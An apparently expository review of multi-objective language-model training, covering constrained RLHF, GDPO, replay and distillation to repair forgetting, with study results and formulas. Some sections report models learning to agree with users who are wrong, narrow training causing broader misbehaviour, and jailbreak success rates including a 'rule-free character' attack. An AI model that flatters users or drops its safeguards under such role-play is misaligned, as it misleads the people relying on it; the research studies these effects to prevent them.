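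with η as the step size. If λ is 1, η is 0.5 and the average cost exceeds the limit by 0.4, λ rises to 1.2, so harm costs more in the next step. Once the policy is below the limit, λ falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness again.

Dai's team applied this to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds with new comparisons each time, combining multi-objective training with iterated RLHF. From the second round, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Helpfulness also improved, so the drop did not come just from refusals. By human ratings, the final model's lead over Alpaca corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

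Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately also produced more consistent labels. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

The researchers compared their method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and GPT-4 judged that even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the method's changing multiplier. The researchers tested no weights between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist, but a developer would have to find it by trial and error.

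The main weakness is that the limit applies to an average. If 95 answers have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 19, the average is zero, so a policy can meet the limit while producing a few extremely harmful answers. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the procedure as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF.

Later work has changed most parts of the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires high confidence that the trained model meets the limit, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. The standard guarantees cover only the average of the policies seen during training, but developers deploy the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026)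 addresses this problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost as the model generates its answer, which can control a narrowed model's behaviour but does not retrain its weights.

### Rewards with a ceiling

Limits can also guard against over-optimisation. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, treat each reward as useful only up to a threshold, past which more of it makes answers worse. Their general formula is

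$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu}\;\;v_0(\pi)+\sum_i\mu_i\,\big(v_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big)$$

where *v*ᵢ is the average of reward *i*, θᵢ is its threshold and μᵢ is its multiplier. In the most successful version, *v*₀ rewards the policy for staying close to the original model, and the multipliers can be negative. A reward below its threshold then gets a positive weight, which raises it, and a reward above its threshold gets a negative weight, which brings it back down.

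The team tested this on GPT-2, which had to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other measures of text quality and variety as a stand-in for the true reward. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best thresholds changed when the researchers considered both together, so developers cannot safely find each threshold separately.

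Policies held at the joint thresholds scored higher than those trained on a fixed weighted sum, and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long as planned. But thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, and finding good ones took ten training runs. Searching for them during a single run took less computation. Both approaches need some access to the true reward, which in practice means asking people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried the method with a learned reward model and found that the multipliers adjusted too slowly and stayed high long after the policy had met its targets. A simpler way of bounding the multipliers corrected this.

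### Mixing trained models instead of rewards

Weights and limits both require developers to choose a trade-off before training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, postpone the choice. They start from one model, train a separate copy on each reward and then average the copies' weights:

$$\theta\;=\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

Here θᵢ stands for all the weights of the copy trained on reward *i*. With two copies, changing λ₁ from 0 to 1 gives a continuous range of models between them, and each new trade-off can be evaluated without further training.

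Averaging two neural networks works here because both start as copies of the same pretrained model and receive only moderate further training, so their weights stay close together. The method relies on the averaged model scoring at least as high on each reward as the average of the copies' scores, taken with the same weighting. This condition generally fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

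The researchers trained LLaMA-7B to summarise news and Reddit posts, using one reward model that focused on completeness and another on factual accuracy. They then compared the averaged models with a series of models trained on different weighted sums of the two rewards. Each method's score was the area between its trade-off curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit, so it did almost as well with two training runs as the other method did with many.

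If averaging traces the Pareto front, some mixture is best for any user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards used in training. This guarantee does not cover a user who cares about something that none of those rewards measures. A developer whose model has forgotten an untested skill is usually in this position. Later methods, which Lu and colleagues review, train a single model that takes the desired reward weights as part of its input. These methods make the trade-off easier to change but, like averaging, depend on choosing the right rewards.

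### Different scores, same training signal

Many current pipelines use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer's training signal, its advantage, is

$$A_j\;=\;\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r*ⱼ is its total reward and std is the standard deviation within the group. Answers with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative ones less so.

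*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that this formula discards information when *r* combines several rewards. Suppose a group contains two answers, and each answer earns one point for each of two tests it passes. If one answer passes neither test and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but dividing by the larger standard deviation gives the same advantages. Training therefore pushes the model equally hard towards an answer that passes one test and an answer that passes both.

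*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, notes the same scale problem, in which a reward with widely varying scores can dominate the total even when the other rewards have substantial weights.

Liu's team at Nvidia proposed GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_j\;=\;\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j}-\text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

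An answer that beats the other on both tests now gets an advantage of +1.41 instead of +0.71. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that adding rewards does not make training steps larger.

Normalising each reward separately does not recover every lost signal. Liu's paper gives the example of three answers, two of which pass only the first test while the third passes only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and the paper presents this as a case where GDPO can tell the two kinds of answer apart. But each answer's two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also add up to zero. When passing one test always means failing the other, developers still have to decide which matters more.

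GDPO also strengthens rewards that the policy has nearly mastered. If 15 of 16 answers are short enough, the one long answer gets −3.75 for length, compared with −0.97 for each long answer when the group is evenly split. This may help explain why GDPO enforced length limits so strictly in the team's experiments.

In training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, replacing GRPO with GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. A seemingly simpler fix, removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, resulted in 29.3% accuracy and no correct formatting.

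The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult school competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
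| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but all three models were still less accurate than before training. Accuracy held steady or improved on most of the easier tests, so the conflict was worst on the hardest problems, where most of each model's answers had exceeded 4,000 tokens before training.

Other researchers adopted GDPO within months. *APE* (2026) uses it to improve prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model to answer questions with a search engine.

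### When the easy objective wins

Much of the lost accuracy came from the models learning to write less first, which is easier than solving harder problems. In the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. The model later regained the lost correctness when trained with GDPO, but with GRPO its correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

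Giving the length reward a lower weight did little to relax the length limit. A policy can earn an easy reward in full even when that reward is small. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With GDPO, the same model's AIME accuracy rose from its initial 55.4% to 57.7%, and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit. With GRPO, accuracy was 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long. The conflict between accuracy and length therefore came partly from the earlier reward rule, which rewarded short answers even when they were wrong.

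Lu's team instead changed the weights during training. Their more flexible method computes the gradient of each objective, which is the direction in which the model's weights should move to improve it. An objective gains weight when its gradient is large, suggesting that the model still has much to learn, or when improving it also helps the others:

$$w_i\;\propto\;w_i^{\text{old}}\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\;\nabla J_i\cdot\sum_k\nabla J_k\right)$$

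Here ∇*J*ᵢ is the gradient of objective *i*, and η and μ control how quickly the weights change. The team trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly, starting with equal weights on the three objectives. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost shifted to accuracy.

With GRPO, this method matched the best fixed weighting's accuracy of 83.6% and cut the average answer from 831 tokens to 650. With another algorithm, RLOO, its answers were shorter and clearer but slightly less accurate than the best fixed weighting's (82.0% against 83.0%). These figures are averages over the best trade-offs each run found, so they do not describe one finished model.

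Changing the weights on the objectives does not always resolve a conflict between them. When Lu and colleagues tried the same objectives on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and changing the weights helped little. They suspect that these models lack the capacity to improve brevity and accuracy at once, or that pretraining has already brought them to the limit of their abilities. In either case, a developer has to accept longer answers or lower accuracy.

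Adding an objective that sounds helpful can also make a model slightly worse at another. The Nvidia team trained a model to write programs that passed tests within the length limit, then added a reward for code that ran without errors. Such code can still give the wrong result. With GDPO, the share of faulty programs on one set of problems fell from 5.6% to 1.8%, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 71.2% to 69.4%. The share of tests passed fell slightly on the other three sets too.

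### Does a second objective protect what the first would damage?

Most of these experiments trained models for two goals that the developers had measured from the start. Protecting a model from narrowing is harder, because developers rarely have examples of everything that might go wrong. In 2025, researchers tested whether alignment data making up less than a quarter of the training set could stop narrow training from causing broader misbehaviour.

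In one test, Qwen3-8B was trained on harmful medical advice. The model was supposed to learn to give bad advice on medical questions, as a stand-in for a useful narrow skill, while behaving well elsewhere. About 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers were meant to preserve that good behaviour, but simply mixing them into the training data was not enough. Giving them enough weight to prevent the misbehaviour also made the model learn the narrow task less well.

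Among the seven methods they compared, the best was a KL penalty on the alignment prompts:

$$\text{loss}\;=\;\text{loss on the task}\;+\;\beta\,\cdot\,\text{average over alignment prompts of }\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL penalty beat more elaborate methods, including one that constrained the model's internal activity and one based on DPO, although a trade-off remained. Mixing teaches a model to imitate one particular answer to each alignment prompt. The KL penalty keeps the model's probabilities for all possible answers close to the original model's, which is harder to achieve by memorising a few replies. It also left the model free to change on medical questions, whereas the penalty in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments kept their model from learning the narrow task. Mixing may have done worse partly because some of the "good" example answers were only better than an alternative.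 A more varied set of safety examples made mixing more effective.

In the second test, the researchers taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using examples in which users sometimes proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The users in these examples were always right, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Protective data in which an assistant corrected false claims about capital cities did not prevent this. Only examples of correcting wrong divisors did. Results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that protection is strongest for cases similar to those developers thought to include.

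A toy experiment showed the same effect with forgetting. The researchers taught a model a colour-labelling rule that applied to several categories of trigger words, then reversed the rule for one category. Accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category mostly protected that word. Adding examples with five words from that category also improved accuracy on some categories the new examples did not cover.

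Harmless training data can also weaken a model's safeguards, and here the choice of training objective may matter. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives on matched tasks, including school mathematics and legal reasoning. Besides SFT and DPO, they tested:

- SFT with a KL penalty
- conditional fine-tuning, which labels training examples as safe or unsafe
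- inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to some training prompts
- ORPO, which imitates good answers while also learning to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones.

They then measured how often prompts designed to defeat the safeguards succeeded, and how strongly the models agreed with statements typical of manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic people.

With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the objectives produced similar attack success rates and differed mainly in how well the model learned the task. Their results diverged with more training. At 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5% of problems, and 9.3% of attacks on it succeeded. With ORPO, slightly fewer attacks succeeded (8.7%), but the model solved only 60.0% of problems.

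The paper concludes that SFT and DPO make models much more vulnerable as training continues, while ORPO and the KL penalty limit the damage. Its averages support only part of this. The attack figures below cover five kinds of attack and all training budgets for the Llama model trained on mathematics:

| Objective | Attacks that succeeded | Change in endorsed traits at large budgets |
|---|---|---|
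| SFT | 8.5% ± 1.2 | Clear increase |
| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 | Clear increase |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% ± 1.4 | Some increase |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% ± 1.4 | Clear increase |
| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 | None detected |
| KL penalty | 11.5% ± 1.6 | None detected |

One attack tells the model to play a character free of all rules, and its success rate rose most steeply with SFT and DPO. Across all five attacks, however, SFT had the second-lowest success rate and the KL penalty had the highest. These figures are averaged over every budget, which may hide some of the later divergence. On the other three tasks, the differences between objectives were within the margin of error.

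ORPO's training also included unsafe answers to avoid, which SFT did not use, so its advantage is not purely due to its objective. DPO used such answers too but did less well, so Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that imitating good answers anchored the model while comparing them with unsafe ones taught it what to reject. They did not test this explanation directly. The KL penalty kept the model's endorsed traits stable but did not make it harder to attack, so a developer who checked only one of those measures would have misjudged what the penalty protected.

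## Does retraining bring lost general abilities back?

Retraining can often bring back a general ability that narrow training has suppressed, sometimes with very little data. If narrow training has erased the ability, the model has to learn it again. A low test score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Evidence about repair is fairly scarce because most published methods prevent forgetting by changing the narrow training itself, so they can't be applied to a model that has already lost abilities.

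### How much do models forget?

Typical losses are smaller than the phrase "catastrophic forgetting" suggests. Harmon and colleagues applied their question-by-question count of forgetting to almost 30 models on 12 public benchmarks. Their correction for guessing subtracts the share of right-to-wrong changes that chance would produce. For questions with *k* options, accuracy *a* before training and *a*′ after it, that share is

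$$F_{\text{chance}}\;=\;\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

The fraction estimates how many of the earlier right answers were lucky guesses, and the other factor is the chance of a wrong answer afterwards. As an invented example, suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 70% to 60%, while 18% of answers change from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Guessing explains four points of each change, so the model has forgotten the answers to 14% of the questions and learned the answers to 4%, although accuracy fell by only 10 points.

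Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low when it affects less than 10% of questions and high when it affects more than 20%. Most of the training they examined caused forgetting on less than 20% of questions. Models that had learned to follow instructions forgot most about culture and general knowledge, and gained most in mathematics. Larger models usually forgot less. Some of the worst results came from narrow data. Models trained on large sets of programming problems forgot a lot and gained little elsewhere, while models trained on a wider mix of reasoning problems generally did better.

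Even these figures may overstate the loss of knowledge. Some of the programming models failed to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter when the options were numbers, and one mathematics model sometimes produced random text in several languages. Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure can count knowledge as lost when the model still has it but the test fails to bring it out.

### Suppressed or erased?

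*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model has lost knowledge or still has it but fails to use it. A model learned one task almost perfectly and then began training on a second. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained it on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not include the answers to the test half, so a high score would mean that the model still had the knowledge. The results suggested that it did.

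A model's style of reasoning can hide its abilities too. The experiments in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* trained models on a different model's answers to ordinary chat prompts. The trained models mostly kept their scores on general knowledge and instruction-following, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers think the trained models had adopted a style of reasoning that they were bad at using.

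The strongest evidence for this explanation is that the damage was easy to undo. A small amount of SFT on chat answers that a model had written before the damage usually restored its mathematical ability quickly. The researchers had not chosen those answers for their mathematical content, so the answers probably did not reteach the skill. Starting a damaged model's answer with a few lines written by its earlier version also helped.

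Retraining did not always restore lost abilities. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not fully recover when the damaging training had changed all its weights. Reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, an alternative repair, did not work consistently. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts at each problem, a damaged Qwen model got closer to its original score but did not reach it, so part of the loss may have been real.

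Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how suppression and erasure can happen in the same training run. They trained a small language model on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, and then only on biographies of new people. When the new people's details overlapped only with group B's, recall of group A collapsed early, partly recovered, and then declined slowly. The recovery happened even though group A never reappeared in the training data. When the new details overlapped with both groups', recall of both declined slowly from the start.

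The researchers reproduced the collapse and recovery in a two-layer network and worked out why they happen. The network represents each person by a vector that has one part in common with everyone else's and one part of its own. If α measures how large the common part is, training on new facts changes the internal representation *h* of an old fact at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt}\;\approx\;-\,\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

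where δ̄ is the average gradient of the new facts' errors. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old facts move together. The shift favours the kinds of answer that are common among the new facts. This hides group A's answers but leaves the differences between its facts almost intact.

Later, the same shift makes it harder to tell the new facts apart, so training reverses it and group A's answers reappear. The reversal depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each representation to a fixed size, and the collapse was permanent without it.

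The slow decline comes from other, smaller changes that are specific to each fact. These accumulate, so undoing the common shift helps less as training continues. This suggests that a model is easier to repair after a short run of narrow training than after a long one. The experiments tested single facts, though, and the results may not carry over to skills such as following instructions. In a pretrained language model, old facts came back without a repair only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers.

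### Replay as a second objective

The oldest defence against forgetting is replay, which mixes earlier or general data into the new training. It is a simple case of multi-objective training, with one term for the new task and another for the old abilities. The pretraining term that InstructGPT's developers added to RLHF is an early example. With it, the objective has the form

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\pi)\;=\;J(\pi)\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln\pi(z)\big]$$

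where *J*(π) is the usual RLHF objective, *z* is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets the weight of the added term.

The KL penalty alone gives less protection because RLHF measures it only on the prompts used for that training. If none of them asks for a translation, the policy's translations can get worse without increasing the penalty. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding the pretraining term reduced the policy's drift compared with the KL penalty alone. The term lessened the drop in general abilities, but it trains the policy only to predict text, so it may do little to protect abilities that came from later training, such as keeping to a requested format.

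InstructGPT's mix prevented the loss of abilities during RLHF, but it was not used to repair a finished model. Most later work on forgetting studies models narrowed by SFT or checkable rewards rather than human feedback, so there is much less evidence about how to recover abilities lost in training on human judgements.

Developers who start from someone else's model rarely have its original training data. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, had the model produce a substitute. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote a plausible user request. They collected 100,000 of these requests. Three models each wrote three answers to every request and scored all nine, and the best answer went into the replay data.

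Ding and Wang then trained the Llama model on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% replay data. Its average on four general tests was 39.0 before training and 39.2 afterwards. When they replaced the reconstructed data set with eight public ones, the averages were between 35.9 and 38.8. A simpler version, in which the Llama model wrote one answer to each of its own requests, reached 38.8. Replay data therefore seems to work best when it resembles what the model originally learned from.

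The experiment does not show how much replay reduced forgetting, because Ding and Wang did not train a model on the medical data alone. They also used a very low learning rate, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that this can preserve general abilities without replay. Ding and Wang's comparison does not include medical scores, so it is unclear how well the models learned the new subject.

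### Shifting weight between old and new skills

Replay leaves developers to decide how much each old skill should count. Phan and colleagues at Meta automated this choice with a method called RECAP, which replays general data during reinforcement learning and adjusts the weights of the objectives as training proceeds. For each objective *k*, it compares the average loss in the latest stretch of training, μₖ, with the average in the stretch before, μ̃ₖ. It also measures how much the loss fluctuates, σₖ. The weights are

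$$\lambda_k\;=\;\frac{K\,e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},\qquad s_k\;=\;\frac{\tilde{\mu}_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde{\mu}_k}$$

where *K* is the number of objectives and *T* controls how far the weights can differ. An objective that has stopped improving and no longer fluctuates has a score *s* of 1. In the researchers' experiments, the reward for using the right answer format soon reached this state, while the reward for correct reasoning kept fluctuating. RECAP therefore moved weight from format to correctness.

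The formula does not quite achieve the method's aim of helping objectives that lag behind. The first term of the score is large when a loss is falling quickly. If an old skill deteriorates and its loss rises steadily from 0.8 in one stretch to 1.0 in the next, its score is about 0.88, so it would get less weight than a skill that holds steady.

The weights also change only slightly. With the default *T* = 5, an objective with a score of 1.3 gets a weight of 1.03, and one with a score of 1 gets 0.97.

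The results were nevertheless good. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images as well as text, on reasoning problems. The table gives four of the nine test scores:

| Test | Before training | Reasoning data only | Replay, equal weights | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking objects in images (LISA) | 65.13 | 57.58 | 65.18 | 67.24 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | 39.49 | 38.55 | 38.06 | 39.72 |
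| University-level questions (MMMU-Pro) | 25.55 | 33.87 | 31.91 | 34.15 |
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 26.29 | 40.74 | 36.07 | 40.83 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered only the first two scores and raised the other seven, so there was little general forgetting to prevent. Replay with equal weights protected object-marking but lost some of the reasoning gain, while RECAP kept both. Adding a KL penalty to equal-weight replay protected object-marking about as well but lowered the mathematics score further, to 33.98.

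RECAP's advantage over equal weights is surprisingly large for such small changes in weight, and the researchers give no margins of error for these scores. They tested RECAP with SFT and checkable rewards but left objectives based on human preferences to future work.

### The original model as a teacher

On-policy distillation can repair a model that has already forgotten. The narrowed model writes answers, and a teacher scores every token. When the aim is to recover old abilities, the teacher can be the model's own earlier version. The procedure is:

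1. Keep a copy of the model from before the narrow training, to serve as the teacher.
2. Give the narrowed model general prompts and sample its answers.
3. Calculate the probability that the teacher would have given to each token in those answers.
4. Score each token by comparing the two models' probabilities.
5. Train the narrowed model to make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
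6. Repeat with new answers from the updated model.

The score for the token *y*ₜ, given the prompt *x* and the tokens before it, is

$$A_t\;=\;\ln\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;-\;\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the narrowed model gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the token's score *A*ₜ is ln(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3. The loss for each token is −*A*ₜ. The average loss over tokens the narrowed model samples is its KL divergence from the teacher, so the method amounts to RLHF with the KL penalty but no reward.

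Scoring every token provides much more information for training than scoring only the whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports that, in one test, distillation reproduced a reinforcement-learning run's results in about one-tenth to one-seventh as many training steps.

The company also used the method to repair a model. It wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. To limit forgetting, some versions also included chat answers that the original Qwen3-8B had written. The company then distilled one of these versions, using the original model as the teacher and general chat prompts unrelated to the documents:

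| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored four of the six points that the 70% version had lost. The drop to 45% was larger, but the published results don't include an attempt to repair that model. Replay therefore provided most of the protection by preventing a much larger loss. No mixture of documents and chat kept the full 85%.

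Company knowledge rose from 36% to 41%, even though the distillation prompts were unrelated to the documents. The model probably already knew some of these facts and became better at answering questions about them, which fits the idea that narrow training often hides knowledge.

A simpler repair would be SFT on answers that the original model wrote earlier, as in the experiments with another model's outputs, but this can also go wrong. When Thinking Machines Lab trained the larger Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model's instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate. The company's explanation is that each small batch differs slightly from the model's usual behaviour, so training on it shifts the model, and the fixed answers no longer match what the model would write. This kind of SFT may therefore help a badly damaged model without fully restoring it, whereas distillation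 keeps scoring the model's latest answers.

Nobody rates answers in this procedure, so human judgement enters only through the teacher, whose earlier training may have included RLHF. Distillation can therefore restore behaviour that people once taught the model, without the need to collect new comparisons. It would also restore any flattery or other bad habits the original model had.

### A wider test of the repair

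Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried the same repair on three new skills and measured recovery more broadly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with SFT on chemistry questions, the use of software tools or medical questions. They then distilled it from the original model on general prompts. The table shows the average score on six general tests, with the new skill in brackets:

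| New skill | Original model | After SFT | SFT, then distillation | Self-distillation instead of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 65.5 (32.1) | 53.4 (66.2) | 60.2 (66.0) | 64.5 (70.2) |
| Tool use | 65.5 (42.9) | 56.0 (63.2) | 63.7 (63.1) | 65.4 (70.6) |
| Medicine | 65.5 (30.1) | 60.2 (35.5) | 62.6 (35.6) | 65.4 (40.2) |

The repair restored 56% of the general ability the model lost when trained on chemistry, 81% when trained on tool use and 45% when trained on medicine. It had almost no effect on the new skills. The model's instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 after chemistry training, and distillation raised it only to 52.9. More distillation or better prompts might have recovered more.

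The last column shows a way to prevent most of the loss. In self-distillation, the same model acts as both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees a worked example *c* along with the prompt. The student answers without the example, and training reduces the divergence between the two:

$$\text{loss}\;=\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

The Qwen model's success rate at using tools rose from 42% to 100% when it was given examples to follow, before any training. It did not simply copy the examples, and its answers stayed fairly close to its usual ones, with a divergence from the original model of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained on the examples with SFT. In self-distillation, the student model therefore had a good target that required a smaller change than SFT. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model all three skills in turn, self-distillation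 preserved the earlier skills, while SFT on each new skill quickly damaged them.

Self-distillation takes about four times as long as SFT, though SFT followed by a repair also takes extra time. Self-distillation also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model was too weak at this and did worse with self-distillation than with SFT. Student models also picked up phrases from their teachers, such as "Based on the text", and used them when the prompt included no text to refer to.

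Detailed feedback from a copy of the model does not always protect old skills either. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that SDPO, a different self-distillation method, caused much more forgetting than the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO.

### One teacher for each skill

Retraining a specialised model only to recover its general abilities could weaken its new skill. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two teachers. The original model scores answers to general prompts, and a saved copy of the specialised model scores answers to specialised prompts. The second teacher is initially identical to the model being retrained, so its scores are all zero. It starts correcting the model only when retraining changes the model's specialised behaviour.

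When a single training step used both teachers, the gradient for restoring general ability and the gradient for preserving the new skill mostly pointed in opposing directions, so they partly cancelled out. Within each set of prompts, many answers also already matched the teacher's preferences, and averaging them with the rest diluted the useful corrections.

To reduce the conflict, Chen and colleagues alternate three steps on general prompts with one on specialised prompts. To strengthen the corrections, they train only on the answers in each batch where the model's probabilities differ most from the teacher's, keeping enough answers to make up 80% of the total difference. They also double the scores on general prompts.

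They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model specialised in role-play and an 8-billion-parameter model specialised in medicine. General ability is an average over nine tests:

| Model | Role-play: general ability | Role-play: new skill | Medicine: general ability | Medicine: new skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.39 | 30.92 | 53.36 | 48.13 |
| Specialised | 30.88 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 54.54 |
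| Repaired, ordinary two-teacher method | 43.78 | 42.86 | 42.29 | 54.79 |
| Repaired, new method | 49.07 | 45.00 | 45.84 | 54.71 |

The new method recovered 81% of the lost general ability in the role-play model but only 39% in the medical one, compared with 57% and 10% for the ordinary method. Both methods preserved the new skill, and role-play improved.

The medical model's instruction-following score had fallen from 84.66 to 48.98, and retraining raised it only to 59.89. Its creative writing score, which specialisation had hardly affected, fell from 36.4 to 31.8 during retraining.

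Avoiding conflict between the two teachers explains only part of the improvement. In the role-play model, mixing three general prompts with every specialised one in the same step raised general ability to 46.10. Separating the two kinds of prompt into different steps added 0.41 points, while selecting answers later added 1.86. Separation helped more in medicine, adding 1.44 points.

Chen and colleagues did not know what data the original model was trained on, so they had to use public prompts instead. Abilities that those prompts rarely called on may have recovered less, but the experiments do not test this explanation. Like the other distillation studies, theirs collected no human judgements for the repair.

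### When distillation fails

A stronger teacher model does not always improve its student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found two conditions for successful distillation: the models should reason in similar ways, and the teacher should have an ability that the student lacks.

The measure of similarity was the share of most likely next tokens that the student and teacher had in common. This overlap rose from about 72% to more than 91% in a successful run but hardly changed in a failed one. The student in both runs was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It gained nothing from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had come from the same kind of training, but it closed more than 80% of its gap to a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had received further reinforcement learning, even though the larger teacher scored slightly higher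 on mathematics tests.

An earlier version of the same model will often meet both conditions, since it has a similar style and still has the ability the narrowed model lost. The first condition may fail if narrow training has greatly changed how the model reasons. In that case, SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation may help. Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 answers for a student that differed from its teacher, and distillation then worked considerably better than without this step.

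Retraining can also erase the new skill if the prompts draw on it. Li and colleagues took a model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning and distilled it from its own earlier version on mathematics problems, and it lost all of the improvement. Thinking Machines Lab avoided this because its chat prompts had little to do with the company documents. Separating prompts is harder when many ordinary tasks use the new skill. If narrow training has improved a model's reasoning but damaged its ability to follow instructions, a general prompt may require both, and distilling from the original model will move both back towards their earlier state.

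Long answers are also a problem because the teacher has to judge text that is less and less like what it would have written. Li and colleagues cut off a student's answers at different points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable at limits of 10,000 or more. Distillation may therefore be less useful for restoring abilities that a model needs over long tasks, such as large programming projects.

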